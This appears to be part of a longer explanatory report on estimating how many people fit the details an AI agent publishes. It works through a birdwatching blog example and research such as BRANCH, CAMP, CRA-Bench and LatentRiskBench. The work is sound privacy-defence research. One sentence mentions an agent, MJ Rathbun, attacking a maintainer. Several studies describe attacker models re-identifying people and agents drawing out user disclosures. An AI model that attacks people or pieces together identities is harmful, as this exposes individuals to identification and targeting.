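*Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for Privacy Risk Estimation* (Zheng, Das and colleagues, 2025) describes BRANCH, a method that reads a text and estimates k, the number of people in the world who fit it. The researchers intended it for people about to post on Reddit or write to a chatbot, who could use the number like a password strength meter. BRANCH uses the same narrowing formula as the tester's case, but a language model chooses which shares to use and supplies their values.

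Suppose the operator of the birdwatching blog runs BRANCH on the tester's employer, neighbourhood and age in years:

1. The model picks out the personal details, or *disclosures*, for which statistics might exist. Here it picks all three.
2. It puts them in an order that makes the statistics easy to find, usually from broad to specific. The share of tech workers who are women, for instance, is easier to find than the share of women who work in tech. For the tester, a sensible order is neighbourhood, age, employer.
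3. It decides which earlier details affect each later one. Living in Lower Quay may change the odds of working at Brackwater Optics, while being 41 probably doesn't. The result is a *Bayesian network*, a map of which facts depend on which.
4. It turns each detail into a question about a population. How many adults live in Lower Quay? What share of them are 41? What share of them work at Brackwater?
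5. It answers each question from memory and rates its own confidence. If confidence is low, it asks something simpler, such as what share of all adults in Port Ellery work at Brackwater.
6. An ordinary program multiplies the answers.

With the figures used so far, the answers are 20,000, 2.5% and 0.2%, and their product is 1. BRANCH reports this product as k, while the earlier calculation added the tester to it. If 10% of Brackwater's staff live in Lower Quay, the correct third answer is 1% and the product is 5. A model is unlikely to have data on where one company's staff live, so it would probably use the simpler question and still report 1. That estimate is too low, which is the cautious error, but it would be too high if few of the staff lived there.

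### How close the estimates come

Zheng and colleagues collected 220 documents with about four disclosures each: 180 Reddit posts (50 of them synthetic) and 40 chatbot conversations. Annotators worked out reference values by following similar steps with published statistics. When they tried the same procedure on 100 groups of known size, such as the government workers in a city, their estimates were off by 22% on average. The researchers trained and tuned the models on 114 documents and tested them on the other 106.

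| | Within a factor of 2 | Within a factor of 5 | Within a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRANCH with o3-mini | 40% | 73% | 81% |
| BRANCH with GPT-4o | 42% | 67% | 78% |
| o3-mini reasoning step by step, without BRANCH | 34% | 59% | 67% |
| Two people annotating the same post | 51% | 79% | 86% |

An estimate counts as correct if it is within a factor of five of the reference value, for example from 100 to 2,500 when the reference value is 500. Two people disagreed by more than a factor of five about a fifth of the time, so the best version of BRANCH was nearly as accurate as a human annotator.

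Much of BRANCH's advantage comes from the third step. When the researchers made the GPT-4o version treat all details as independent, its score at a factor of five fell from 67% to 55%. For one post that mentioned both autism and social anxiety, o3-mini without BRANCH used the 10% rate of social anxiety in the general population, although the researchers put the rate among autistic people at 50%.

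Single statistics were less of a problem, with o3-mini off by 17% on average on questions about one attribute. Four errors of that size in the same direction would not double the result, so the large errors must have other causes. The researchers attributed 46% of o3-mini's errors to badly framed questions, usually too specific to answer, and 21% to leaving out disclosures that mattered. Web search hardly helped, because for 71% of the questions the first ten results contained no evidence.

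The test was easier than a filter's job in one important way, because Zheng and colleagues gave every model the correct list of disclosures. A model that would have overlooked the tester's employer therefore did not score lower for it. When GPT-4o worked without the list and without BRANCH, its score dropped by at least five points, to about 50%. However, the models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may well estimate better.

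### Measuring error in bits

The reference values ranged from 1 to about 56 million. Suppose one estimate is 100 when the true k is 2, and another is 1,000,098 when the true k is 1,000,000. Both are too high by 98, but only the first would mislead anyone about their safety. Zheng and colleagues therefore compare logarithms:

*log error = |log2(estimated k) − log2(reference k)|*

The first estimate is off by 5.6 bits and the second by almost nothing. Percentage error would work less well, because an estimate can be thousands of per cent too high but never more than 100% too low. GPT-4o's average percentage error was about four times that of a Llama model that it beat on every other measure. BRANCH with o3-mini had an average log error of 2.0 bits, which corresponds to a factor of four.

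The formula scores overestimates and underestimates alike, but the difference matters a great deal to a filter. If the operator's minimum is 20 people, an estimate of 50 for a true k of 10 lets a dangerous post through, while an estimate of 10 for a true k of 50 only blocks a harmless one. The formula counts both errors as 2.3 bits. BRANCH with o3-mini estimated k at more than five times its true value in 12% of cases, and those estimates were about 30 times too high on average.

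Repeating the estimate gives some warning of such errors. Zheng and colleagues ran the GPT-4o version five times on each Reddit post in the test. The mean of the five results was within a factor of five 86% of the time when they varied less than average, but only 49% of the time when they varied more.

### Who could use a k of 1

Even at k = 1, a reader needs other information to name the person. Zheng and colleagues assume the reader already knows the circumstances described in the post and knows someone of the right age, gender and location. A close friend might fit that description, but a stranger usually doesn't, since few public databases record who had a bad week at work or who tests a birdwatching app.

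For the tester, the estimate therefore describes what a colleague at Brackwater could work out. That is a reasonable standard for a public blog, but it overstates the risk that anyone else could identify the tester. The estimate also helps little with the username, because if only one person uses tarn_otter, k is 1 whether or not the account can be linked to a name.

### When a rare detail looks safe

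In August, Siyan, Yu and Hirschberg (2026) presented a cheaper version of BRANCH in *Beyond Direct Identifiers*. They wanted to use it in systems where a small, trusted model rewrites a user's question before sending it to a more powerful model run by someone else, to reward rewrites that fit many people. To train and test such systems, they assembled PUPA-SD, a set of 166 real chatbot queries in which users reveal something about themselves, sometimes without any name or address.

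Their version has to find the disclosures itself. On 50 synthetic texts with known answers, it scored 72.5 out of 100 on F1, which combines the share of reported disclosures that are real with the share of real disclosures that the system reports. Before the final tuning, the same model found 79% of the real disclosures.

Siyan and colleagues did not check the estimates against real population statistics. They confirmed that queries with more personal information tended to get lower estimates (a correlation of −0.40), but acknowledged that the method guarantees this pattern even if the estimates are wrong.

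A more serious problem arises when the model can't produce an estimate. The program then assumes a population of 400 million, roughly the number of English speakers, and scores the text as

*score = log2(k) ÷ log2(400 million)*

so that 1 is the safest possible result. The instructions for finding disclosures also tell the model to leave out anything that official statistics don't cover. Suppose the tester once landed a glider on a moving ferry, and everyone in Port Ellery remembers it. No statistics office counts such people.

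| What the agent writes about the tester | Estimated k | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing personal | 400 million | 1.00 |
| Is 41 and lives in Lower Quay | 500 | 0.31 |
| Is 41, lives in Lower Quay and works at Brackwater | 1 | 0.00 |
| Once landed a glider on a moving ferry | 400 million | 1.00 |

The most identifying sentence gets the same score as one that reveals nothing about the person. If the agent adds the glider to the tester's age and neighbourhood, the estimate stays at 500, because the software doesn't use the landing on a ferry to narrow the group. The original BRANCH has a milder form of this weakness, because it also selects the details that someone could look up.

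Siyan and colleagues suspect that the fallback affected their results. Most of the small models they tested had average scores between 0.94 and 0.96 both before and after tuning. They suggest that many rewritten queries either contained no disclosures or had become impossible to estimate, but they did not measure how often each happened. One tuned model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, scored 0.95 even though it still passed on 63% of the names and other explicit identifiers in the queries.

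Some measures are designed to ignore how rare a detail is. *Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)* (2026) scores how much of a private value a model gives away, so an exact age counts as full disclosure whether it is 21 or 100. This makes different kinds of detail comparable, but an age of 100 fits far fewer people than an age of 21. The paper leaves the resulting risk of identification out of its scope and calls measuring it "a research problem in its own right".

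### Counting people on a real list

Software can use population data, instead of a language model's memory, to estimate how many people fit a set of details. For *RAT-Bench* (2026), a test of anonymisation tools, Krčo, Yao and colleagues had a language model infer details from anonymised text, then calculated the risk of re-identification from US census records using the statistical method of Rocher and colleagues. They counted a person as re-identified if fewer than five people were likely to share the details, a limit that British health guidance also uses. The figures apply only to the US, so *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI* (2026) rebuilt the test with Malaysian records. Neither version can count a group, such as glider pilots on ferries, unless a census has asked about the details that define it.

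*PrivMeSA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts people directly. It studies a hospital's AI model that asks outside models for advice about emergency patients. A language model acting as the attacker reads all the messages sent during a visit and extracts details such as age, sex, vital signs and complaint. A program then counts how many of the 205,504 patients in a research database had a matching visit. The paper treats a patient as re-identifiable if ten or fewer patients match, because the US agency that runs Medicare withholds any count below 11.

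The researchers also counted the patients who match all of a person's visits, which resembles reading all the posts about the tester together. In one set-up, a small model rewrote each outgoing message separately. Ten or fewer patients matched for 42% of single visits, but when the researchers linked each patient's visits, ten or fewer matched for 91% of patients.

This k is exact only for that database. A reader who doesn't know that the patient is in it would have to consider everyone else who fits, so the count exaggerates the danger from strangers. The count can also understate the danger, because a detail that the database doesn't record, such as the patient's famous brother, doesn't change it. If the attacker misreads a detail and the patient's own record no longer matches, Wang and colleagues exclude the visit, although a more careful reader might have identified the patient.

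### Letting an attacker try

Another way to measure the risk is to have an AI agent try to name the person, as Wen and Li did with their fictional interviews. The agent might find evidence that a population count misses, such as a tarn_otter account on another site or a newspaper report about the glider.

If a model correctly names the person described in a text, the text is dangerous. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the text is safe, because a stronger model, a new web page or a colleague's memory might still reveal who the person is. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) therefore advises testing a text against several attacker models before release. For a blog, the test is also risky because, if it succeeds, the filter then holds the name that the tester wanted to keep private.

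*Conformal Privacy Auditing* (Huang, Haffari and colleagues, 2026) turns such attempts into a number that resembles k. The attacker ranks a fixed list of candidates and gives each a share of its confidence. The researchers first run it on documents whose subjects they know, adding up the confidence from the top of each ranking until they reach the right person. They use these totals to set a cut-off that keeps the right person on the shortlist in, say, 95% of cases. For a new document, they apply the cut-off and count the candidates on the shortlist.

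The length of the shortlist depends heavily on what the attacker knows. In a collection of 1,268 court records, the median shortlist contained all 1,268 when the attacker had only basic information about each case, but only one when the attacker had keywords from each case.

The estimate also depends on how certain the auditor wants to be. For a more heavily redacted version of the records, the median shortlist had 4 candidates at 95% certainty and 19 at 99%. An operator who blocked documents with fewer than 10 candidates would block the typical document at 95% and publish it at 99%. The stated certainty holds only for the attacker used in the calibration. When Huang and colleagues calibrated with ten known posts per blogger and tested with one, the shortlist included the right person 83.5% of the time instead of the intended 95%.

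### How people read the number

If a filter holds a draft for review, the reviewer has to understand its estimate. In *Supporting Informed Self-Disclosure*, Krsek, Ye and colleagues (2026) showed 44 Reddit users comic strips in which a character wants to post about something sensitive, such as harassment by an ex-partner, and sees an estimate of how many people the post fits. The participants wrote 132 reflections on what the character would think and do next.

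In 74% of the reflections, the character became more aware of the risk, and in about two-thirds of those the character also felt anxious or distressed. Most characters edited their posts, but in 25 reflections the character gave up on posting, deleted what they had written or left Reddit. These reactions were imagined, so they don't show how often real users would do the same.

Several participants misunderstood the number. One read k = 100 as a 100% chance of identification. Another took k = 20 to mean a 1-in-20 chance and described the character as relieved. The chance is 1 in 20 for a reader who picks at random among the 20 people, but an ex-partner or an employer wouldn't do that.

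Krsek and colleagues recommend plain wording, such as telling users that their details narrow them down to 20 people. They also recommend explaining how the tool reached its estimate, showing how someone could exploit the details, and suggesting edits that keep the point of the post. The reviewer of the birdwatching blog would need much the same help, because a reviewer who sees only "k = 40" can't tell that the employer accounts for most of the narrowing, or that the estimate leaves out the glider.

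### What an estimate can justify

A low estimate is a good reason to block a post automatically. Each share in the formula is at most 1, so including any details the filter missed could not raise the estimate. The remaining risk is that the model has set one of the shares too low and the filter blocks a harmless post as a result.

A high estimate is weaker grounds for publishing. If the operator's limit is 20 and estimates are accurate to within a factor of five, the filter could block any draft with an estimate below 4 and publish any with an estimate above 100, but would need a human reviewer to decide on those in between. It would publish the tester's neighbourhood and age (500 people), send the employer and neighbourhood (40) to the reviewer, and block all three details together (1). However, about one in eight of BRANCH's estimates is too high by more than a factor of five, even when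 the model has the correct list of details.

The method would have even more difficulty with a long-running blog. None of Zheng and colleagues' documents contained more than about ten disclosures, and they leave estimates for someone's whole posting history to future work. Until someone tests that, an operator has good reason to publish automatically only when the estimate is far above the limit, stays stable when repeated, and covers every personal detail on record. If the model can't estimate one of those details, the filter should hold the draft for human review instead of assuming that 400 million people fit that detail.

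## How does a filter that remembers earlier posts work, and how has it done in tests?

An estimate of k is only as accurate as the list of facts it is based on. A filter with memory keeps such a list, called the *disclosure record*, for each person the agent writes about. Before a new post goes out, the filter adds the post's facts to the record and estimates how many people would fit everything in it. Parts of this design exist in working software, but researchers have tested them mostly on chatbots and office tasks.

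### From draft to verdict

The procedure below is a synthesis of several systems, none of which carries out all of it for public posts.

1. List every fact the draft reveals about a person, including anything a reader could infer.
2. Decide which person each fact concerns, and find that person's record or start a new one.
3. Add the new facts to a provisional copy of the record.
4. Estimate k for the whole copy, for example with BRANCH. If the blog has already named the person, check instead whether the copy would let a stranger locate or contact them.
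5. Compare the result with the operator's limit.
6. If everyone in the draft passes, publish it and replace the old records with the copies. Otherwise intervene, and record only what eventually goes out.

For unnamed people, the rule in steps 4 and 5 is

*publish only if k(R + F) ≥ K for every person in the draft*

where R is the person's existing record, F is the new facts and K is the smallest acceptable anonymity set. A stateless filter can only calculate k(F).

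Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PlanTwin*, built a gatekeeper that works in much the same order, although it protects files. It controls which details about the files on someone's computer are disclosed to an AI model in the cloud. Each kind of detail has a score, such as 0.5 for a file's type and 3 for a link to another file. The gatekeeper adds up the scores of all the details already disclosed about a file, and rejects any request that would take the total over that file's limit. A rejected request adds nothing to the total, because it discloses nothing.

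In 60 invented tasks, none of the passwords, keys or personal details in the files reached the cloud model. This is weak evidence that the running total works, because a separate step had already reduced every file to a few fixed categories. Yu and colleagues list continuously monitoring k as one of the stronger alternatives to fixed costs.

A disclosure record has to cover everything readers can find. Before switching the filter on, the operator needs to fill the record from existing posts and from pages other people wrote, such as a list of contributors. Deleted posts should stay in the record, since someone may have copied them. Each entry also needs a date so the filter can work out what a phrase like "last week" refers to.

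Even a small error rate in step 1 leaves many disclosures undetected. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) used a language model to find posts in which agents revealed something about their owners. The model flagged 14.0% of 44,588 posts, and 34.6% of the 10,659 agents had published at least one flagged post. When people checked a sample of the posts the model had cleared, they found that 1.7% did reveal something. The model had cleared 33,480 posts, so it probably missed more than 500. The study judged each post separately, so it can't show how many owners a reader could identify by combining an agent's posts.

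### The four posts with a record

Suppose the operator of the birdwatching blog sets K at 20 and keeps the same margins, so the filter publishes above 100, blocks below 4 and sends anything in between to a reviewer. Suppose also that the details are independent, as in the simplest version of the earlier calculation.

| Draft | Record if published | k | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Works at Brackwater Optics | Employer | 2,000 | Publish |
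| 2. Lives in Lower Quay | Employer, neighbourhood | 40 | Send to reviewer, who approves it |
| 3. Turned 41 last week | Employer, neighbourhood, age, birthday within seven days | About 1 | Block |
| 4. Posts as tarn_otter | Employer, neighbourhood, username | No reliable estimate | Send to reviewer |

The third draft fails by a wide margin, mainly because of the words "last week". The filter blocks it, so the age is not in the record when the fourth draft arrives. No population statistic covers the account tarn_otter, so the reviewer has to find out what the account has revealed elsewhere or ask the tester.

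The filter should also record what readers can infer from details such as the power cut in the second draft. If the electricity company's notice shows that only a quarter of Lower Quay's homes lost power, about 10 people fit the description instead of 40, and the reviewer should reject the draft.

The procedure also gives priority to whatever the agent writes first. In the first post, a joke about a trained eye uses more than half of the bits that the limit allows. The filter may then have to block a later post that mentions something more useful about the tester. A list of facts approved in advance would avoid this.

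### People the blog has named

Once the blog has named someone, k no longer helps them. Suppose the app's credits page names a volunteer. One post mentions that she swims at the harbour baths, another that she swims before work, and a third that she never misses a Wednesday. After the third post, a stranger knows where and when to find her.

The filter could therefore hold back any draft that, combined with earlier posts, would reveal a person's contact details, home or work address, or where they will be at a particular time. It needs memory for this too, because the place and the time may come from different posts. The rule would probably have allowed MJ Rathbun's attack on Shambaugh, which was about his decisions as a maintainer, not his whereabouts.

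### Which posts are about the same person?

The hardest step is deciding whose record a fact belongs in. Suppose another agent writes a blog for a medication-reminder app. It begins one post with "My reviewer found a gap in the dosage page," and a week later it writes, "The nurse from Tuesday wants bigger buttons." The two descriptions share no words that would help a program match them, but anyone who joined Tuesday's call may know that the only nurse on it also reviews the app's pages.

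Linguists call this problem *coreference*. *Findings of the Fourth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution* (2025), which reports on a competition between programs, defines the task as finding expressions that refer to the same real-world entity and grouping them. It also notes that in studies from 2023 and 2024, language models struggled with this and did not beat specialised systems. Current models are probably better.

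Good test material is scarce, particularly for long texts. According to *Findings of the Fifth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution* (2026), widely used collections consist mostly of short and medium-length documents, often under 1,000 tokens, because tracking people and things through a long text is difficult and laborious for annotators. Some collections of longer texts cover only the characters in novels. Blogs are even harder to annotate because the mentions are in separate posts and the clue that connects them may not be on the blog.

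If the filter misses a link, it loses much of the benefit of having a memory. Suppose it puts the birdwatching tester's employer in one record, and the neighbourhood and age in years in another. About 2,000 people fit one record and 500 fit the other, so both pass easily, but only about two people fit the two records combined. The opposite mistake, merging two people's records, usually makes k too low, so the filter blocks harmless posts.

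Small error rates add up here too. If the filter assigns each new mention to the right record 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all three links between four posts about the same person right 86% of the time, but all eleven links between twelve posts right only 57% of the time. The people an agent mentions most often are therefore the most likely to have their records split, though a single missed link isn't always dangerous.

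The agent can often tell which person a fact is about, because it got the fact from someone's account in the project's chat. It could attach a private label to each person in a draft, such as the account's internal number, and the filter could remove the labels before publication. The filter would still need to check the labels, since the agent might omit one or attribute one person's message to another.

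Readers never see those labels, so they may not realise that the nurse and the reviewer are the same person. In that case, merging the two records would make the filter stricter than necessary. But the operator can't know what the nurse's colleagues will recognise, so if two descriptions could plausibly refer to one person, it is safer to estimate k for the merged record, even though this will block some posts needlessly.

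### Keeping the record away from the agent

Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, provide a reason not to simply give the agent the disclosure record and tell it to be careful. They simulated 300 users, each with 24 personal attributes drawn from US census data, who talked to a support agent over 80 sessions. The software summarised every session in both versions of the experiment, but the agent could read the summaries in only one.

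When the agent had access to memory of earlier sessions, 38.1% of its replies stated, asked about or assumed a detail from one of them. Users often confirmed these details. In later turns, users revealed an attribute outright in 18.5% of their messages, compared with 12.1% when the agent had no memory. A model could eventually infer more about users from the conversations with memory than from those without it, and the gap generally widened as the sessions went on.

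A blog has no user who confirms each guess, so the effect on an agent's posts may be smaller. Repeating a published fact also doesn't reduce k, but it brings scattered facts together in one post, where a casual reader will notice them. Kaneko and colleagues found that a short instruction not to state or assume users' attributes reduced leakage to about the level without memory and kept most of the improvement in the agent's replies. For a publishing agent, letting only the filter read the record would be safer still.

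In the experiment, the model that wrote the summaries was told to record only what the user had said, but it sometimes also included details that the agent had introduced and the user had not corrected. A disclosure record with the same fault would contain facts that no post had revealed, so the filter would underestimate k.

The record is itself dangerous because it gathers facts from many posts in one place. Anyone who stole it would not have to work out which posts belong together.

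### CAMP's running score

CAMP, the system by Panjwani that masks personal details in chatbot conversations, keeps a running list of what a user has revealed. Presidio, with some extra recognisers, finds the details in each message before it goes to an outside company's model. CAMP then calculates

*score = sum of w(v) × (1 + 0.3 × deg(v))*

where v is a type of detail that has appeared so far, w(v) is its weight, and deg(v) is the number of other types that have appeared in the same conversation. The weights include 0.30 for an organisation, 0.50 for a location, 0.60 for a person's name and 0.90 for a date of birth. When the score reaches a threshold, CAMP replaces the real details throughout the conversation's history with invented ones, sends the altered history to the model, and restores the real details in the reply.

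Panjwani presents the connections between types as a graph. But CAMP connects every type to every other type in the conversation, so with n types the formula reduces to

*score = sum of the weights × (1 + 0.3 × (n − 1))*

The score therefore depends only on which types of detail have appeared. An employer and a location give (0.30 + 0.50) × 1.3 = 1.04, which is below all three thresholds Panjwani tested (1.5, 2.0 and 2.5). The result is the same for an employer with 20 staff as for one with 200,000, and for a country as for a street. If a user names a city and later a street in it, the street doesn't change the score, because both are locations.

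The table of weights has no entry for an age or a username. After all four posts about the birdwatching tester, the score would still be 1.04 and CAMP would not intervene. If the software treated "turned 41 last week" as a date of birth, the score would jump to 2.72, above every threshold. A full name alone scores only 0.60, even though it may be enough to identify the user.

Panjwani tried CAMP on four invented conversations. The table shows the turn at which CAMP first intervened at each threshold, and how many types of detail reached the outside model when Presidio ran without CAMP.

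| Conversation | Turns | Threshold 1.5 | Threshold 2.0 | Threshold 2.5 | Types exposed without CAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 8 | Turn 4 | Turn 4 | Turn 4 | 5 |
| Hiring | 7 | Turn 2 | Turn 2 | Turn 2 | 6 |
| Finance | 8 | Turn 2 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | 3 |
| General | 10 | Turn 3 | Turn 5 | Turn 5 | 5 |

Panjwani reports that with CAMP's threshold set at 2.0, no real details reached the outside model in any of the conversations. That can't be true of every message, because CAMP forwards messages unchanged until the score reaches the threshold, except for a few items it always blocks, such as bank account numbers.

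In the general conversation, the score reached 1.5 by turn 3, but CAMP, with a threshold of 2.0, waited until turn 5 to act. No type of detail has a weight above 1.00, so at least two types must already have been sent. Panjwani assumes an attacker who can read the outside company's logs, and those logs would still contain the earlier messages. The reported zero can therefore only describe the history after CAMP rewrote it.

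The published scores also don't all follow from the formula. The five types listed for the healthcare conversation should give a final score of 8.03, but the paper reports 6.82. Nobody tried to identify the users from what the model received, so the test can't show whether any threshold corresponds to a safe k.

Rewriting the history is even less useful on a public blog, because people may have read or copied an old post before the operator edits it. The filter has to act before the blog publishes the post that completes the identification.

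Early disclosures may also matter more than a slow build-up. In tests of conversations between AI agents, *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) found that 62.2% of first-time disclosures came between the first and third turns, in runs of up to 20 turns, and that later turns added little. If blogs followed the same pattern, gradual leaks like the one about the tester would be less common, and a filter that waited for a score to build up would miss most disclosures.

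### Adding up a whole conversation

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) uses the term *conversational risk accumulation* for conversations that become harmful even though each turn looks acceptable. Its framework combines three signals: how far the conversation has moved from its opening request, how much the model has revealed about people and organisations, and whether the model has become less likely to refuse.

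The signal for revealed information resembles a disclosure record. The software creates an entry for each person, organisation or place that it finds. A person's entry has slots for name, employer, role, location, schedule and contact details. The formula is

*signal = sum of (weight of the facts revealed × share of slots filled²) ÷ highest possible total weight*

Squaring the share makes a nearly complete profile score much higher than one with only a few facts. If all six slots have equal weight, a person with every slot filled scores eight times as high as a person with three filled.

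This version would not create an entry for the birdwatching tester, because its detector looks for names and "our tester" isn't one. Brackwater and Lower Quay would get separate entries. To match mentions of the same person, the software ignores capitalization, applies simple nickname rules and otherwise requires identical wording. It could match "Bob" with "Robert", but not the reviewer with the nurse.

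To test the framework, Mishra and colleagues created CRA-Bench. Its first release has 1,200 invented conversations with eight user messages each. Half are harmful, and the other half are harmless counterparts on similar topics. The first release covers three kinds of harm. In one, *aggregation leakage*, a user collects innocent-looking facts about someone until they are enough to identify or target that person. A second release of the same size has more varied wording, and an extended set has 2,000 conversations.

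The main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a filter scores a randomly chosen harmful conversation higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Mishra and colleagues also set each filter's threshold to catch 90% of harmful conversations in a separate sample, then measured how many harmless ones it flagged.

| Filter, tested on the first release | AUROC, all harms | AUROC, aggregation leakage | Harmless conversations flagged |
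|---|---|---|---|
| Largest drift in any one turn | 0.553 | 0.000 | 67% |
| Three signals with fixed weights | 0.598 | 0.159 | 67% |
| CRA-Net, a small network trained on the signals over time | 0.993 | 1.000 | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini reading the full conversation | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0% |

With fixed weights, the framework did worse than chance at ranking conversations with aggregation leakage as riskier than their harmless twins. The harmless twins were about historical figures such as Marie Curie, while the harmful conversations were about people with fictional names. The detector found more names and places in the harmless twins, so it rated them as riskier.

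The same flaw makes the perfect scores hard to interpret. A model could separate the two groups by detecting that one is about famous scientists, without adding up any facts. CRA-Net apparently did not learn a general way to recognise accumulation. Its AUROC on aggregation leakage was 0.000 when Mishra and colleagues trained it without examples of that harm. Its overall score fell from 0.993 to 0.829 on the more varied second release, even with full training.

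CRA-Net also did badly when a threshold chosen on invented conversations was applied to a set that included 750 harmful conversations written by people. It caught only 21% of the harmful ones, even though its AUROC on that set was a respectable 0.919. An operator who tuned a blog's filter on invented posts could have the same problem.

The results also don't show how much memory itself helps. Even the simplest filter in the table, which appears to judge one turn at a time, uses some history because it measures each turn's distance from the opening request. CRA-Bench doesn't directly test re-identification through public posts, either. Its conversations are between a chatbot and one user, and its labels mark whether a conversation is harmful, not whether a reader could name an anonymous person.

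### The same action after two histories

*LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) compares verdicts with and without history more directly. Its core is 100 risky office tasks, each paired with a harmless version that ends in the same action. In one pair, an agent submits a form to a marketing partner. The risky version of the form combines customers' identifying details with their purchases, while the harmless version contains only totals and approved details.

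A language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged each final action twice. One judgement used only the action. For the other, the model also saw the earlier steps and background records, such as approvals, and had to work out the current state of the task before giving a verdict. The researchers used these measures:

- *State-reconstruction gain* is the share of risky tasks the model caught with the history and records, minus the share it caught from the action alone.
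- *Constant-action specificity* is the share of harmless twins that the model let through when it had the history and records.
- *Residual risk* is the share of risky tasks in which a violation remains after a filter has acted.

The model caught 9% of the risky tasks from the action alone and 96% with the history and records. It let through 94% of the harmless twins. A quarter of the tasks involved ordinary facts that became sensitive only in combination. These tasks most closely match the tester's case, and the model caught 2 of 25 from the action alone and 24 of 25 with the history.

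Cong and colleagues acknowledge that the low score partly results from the test's design. Twins share the same final action, so a filter that sees only the action can't tell them apart, just as a stateless filter can't tell whether the draft about the tester's age is safe. The 96% is more informative, because the model could have missed the relevant facts even when given the history. But part of the gain may come from the background records, which were also missing when the model judged the action alone.

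Some filters did not work well enough even with the history. The researchers also measured how much risk several existing types of filter left on these 100 tasks.

| Filter | Residual risk |
|---|---|
| Keyword search | 100% |
| Rules applied to each step | 100% |
| Rules that also read earlier steps, without working out the current state | 92% |
| Language model judging the current action | 67% |
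| GuardAgent, which reasons about the whole sequence of steps | 39% |

The rules that read earlier steps still missed nearly everything. A blog's filter could fail the same way if it stored every post but never combined the facts about one person. However, the rules took 31 milliseconds per check and the model that worked out the state took 430, so working out the state was probably not the only difference between them.

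The language model's 67% is harder to explain. If the model was given only the action, it should also have blocked about a third of the harmless twins, but the paper reports few false alarms, so it was probably given some of the context too.

A check that worked out the state cost about $0.0028. At that price, checking the birdwatching blog's 60 monthly posts would cost about 17 cents, although the model would have much more to read for a blog with years of history.

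LatentRiskBench tests whether filters catch violations of written company policies. Like CRA-Bench, it doesn't directly test whether a reader could identify someone from public posts. Tests of memory are rare. Cong and colleagues examined seven other safety benchmarks for agents. Four had no risks that depended on reconstructing the state, and the highest share of such risks in the other three was 14%.

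### Counting everyone who fits all the messages

The hospital study by Wang and colleagues is closer to the procedure for a blog, because it calculates k for everything already sent. The researchers trained the hospital's own model to reveal less when it asks outside models for advice. After each practice visit, a program counted the patients who fit all the messages from that visit together. The model earned a higher reward when more patients fit, when it revealed fewer personal details and when its medical answers were right.

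The table shows the share of visits that match ten or fewer people in the database, then the share of patients whose linked visits match ten or fewer.

| Protection | Gemma 4 12B, one visit | Gemma 4 12B, visits linked | Granite 4.2 8B, one visit | Granite 4.2 8B, visits linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to protect privacy | 48% | 92% | 74% | 99% |
| Rewriting each message separately | 1% | 8% | 42% | 91% |
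| Training on all the messages in a visit | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The system needed training to protect personal details. With an untrained Gemma model, the same system revealed a personal detail in 90% of cases. The trained model's medical answers were also more accurate on average than those from the version that rewrote each message (59% compared with 53%).

The reward covered only one visit at a time, but the protection held when the researchers linked the visits. With the trained Gemma model, an attacker could extract an average of 1.35 identifying facts per visit, compared with 5.96 when the model only had instructions. After linking, the median patient still shared all the extracted facts with 3,587 others. An agent that reveals very little in each post may therefore need less help from a disclosure record.

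Such restraint is harder on a blog. A doctor's question can often refer to "an older adult" and work just as well, but a post thanking a volunteer is about that particular person. The patients had at most ten visits each, while an agent may mention someone in dozens of posts. The hospital's records also showed which visits belonged to the same patient, so the system never had to work out whether two descriptions referred to one person, as a blog filter would with the reviewer and the nurse.

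## What can a filter do when the details add up, and what remains out of its reach?

When a draft would take k below the operator's limit, a filter can make a detail vaguer, leave it out, hold the post for a person to review, or stop the agent from writing about that person at all. Telling the agent to protect privacy is simpler, but some models ignore such instructions. Even the best filter controls only what its own agent publishes next, not what the blog has already revealed, what other people publish, or what readers know.

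### Vaguer, shorter, later or never

The third draft about the birdwatching app's tester says they "turned 41 last week". The blog has already named Brackwater Optics and Lower Quay. About 40 people match both details, and the operator wants at least 20 possible matches to remain. Suppose 20% of Port Ellery's adults are in their forties and 60% are over 40.

| What the post says about the tester's age | Others who fit |
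|---|---|
| "turned 41 last week" | 0.02 |
| "is 41" | 1 |
| "is in their forties" | 8 |
| "is over 40" | 24 |
| Nothing | 40 |

Replacing "41" with "in their forties" raises the number of other people who fit from about 1 to about 8, which is better but still below the limit. To pass, the wording has to fit at least half of the 40 people who remain. "Over 40" does, but it tells readers so little that the agent might as well leave the age out. The post doesn't need the age to make its point, which is that the tester checks every screen by hand.

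Vagueness would have helped more in the first post. If the agent had written "a day job in manufacturing", which might fit 5% of adults, 1,000 people would still have matched once the neighbourhood was known, and 25 once the exact age was known too. The blog could then have published the age, "41", but not the birthday.

Vague descriptions of the same fact can also combine into a more precise one. If one post says the tester is "in their forties" and another says the tester is too young for the over-45s' swimming club, readers can work out that the tester is between 40 and 45. The filter should therefore pick one vague wording for each fact and reuse it, much as Sweeney advised publishers never to make a value more specific in a later table.

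A filter can hold a post and let a person make the final decision, but people are poor at spotting what a text reveals. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 Americans short invented comments and asked which of eight attributes, such as age or occupation, a language model could infer. The participants did only slightly better than chance. When they tried to rewrite each comment to block a particular inference, they succeeded 28% of the time, less often than ChatGPT. Most people paraphrased, which worked worst, while vaguer or more ambiguous wording worked better.

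A reviewer therefore shouldn't have to find the problem alone. They can decide better than software whether a detail is worth publishing, or they can ask the tester.

The last option is for the agent to stop mentioning the tester. This keeps k at about 40 for readers who rely only on the blog, but the agent has to stop permanently, including in comments. If it stops just after a reader guesses the right employer, its silence confirms the guess, as a selective refusal would.

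### Rewriting against a simulated attacker

A filter can find better wording by attacking its own drafts. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, used two roles for a language model:

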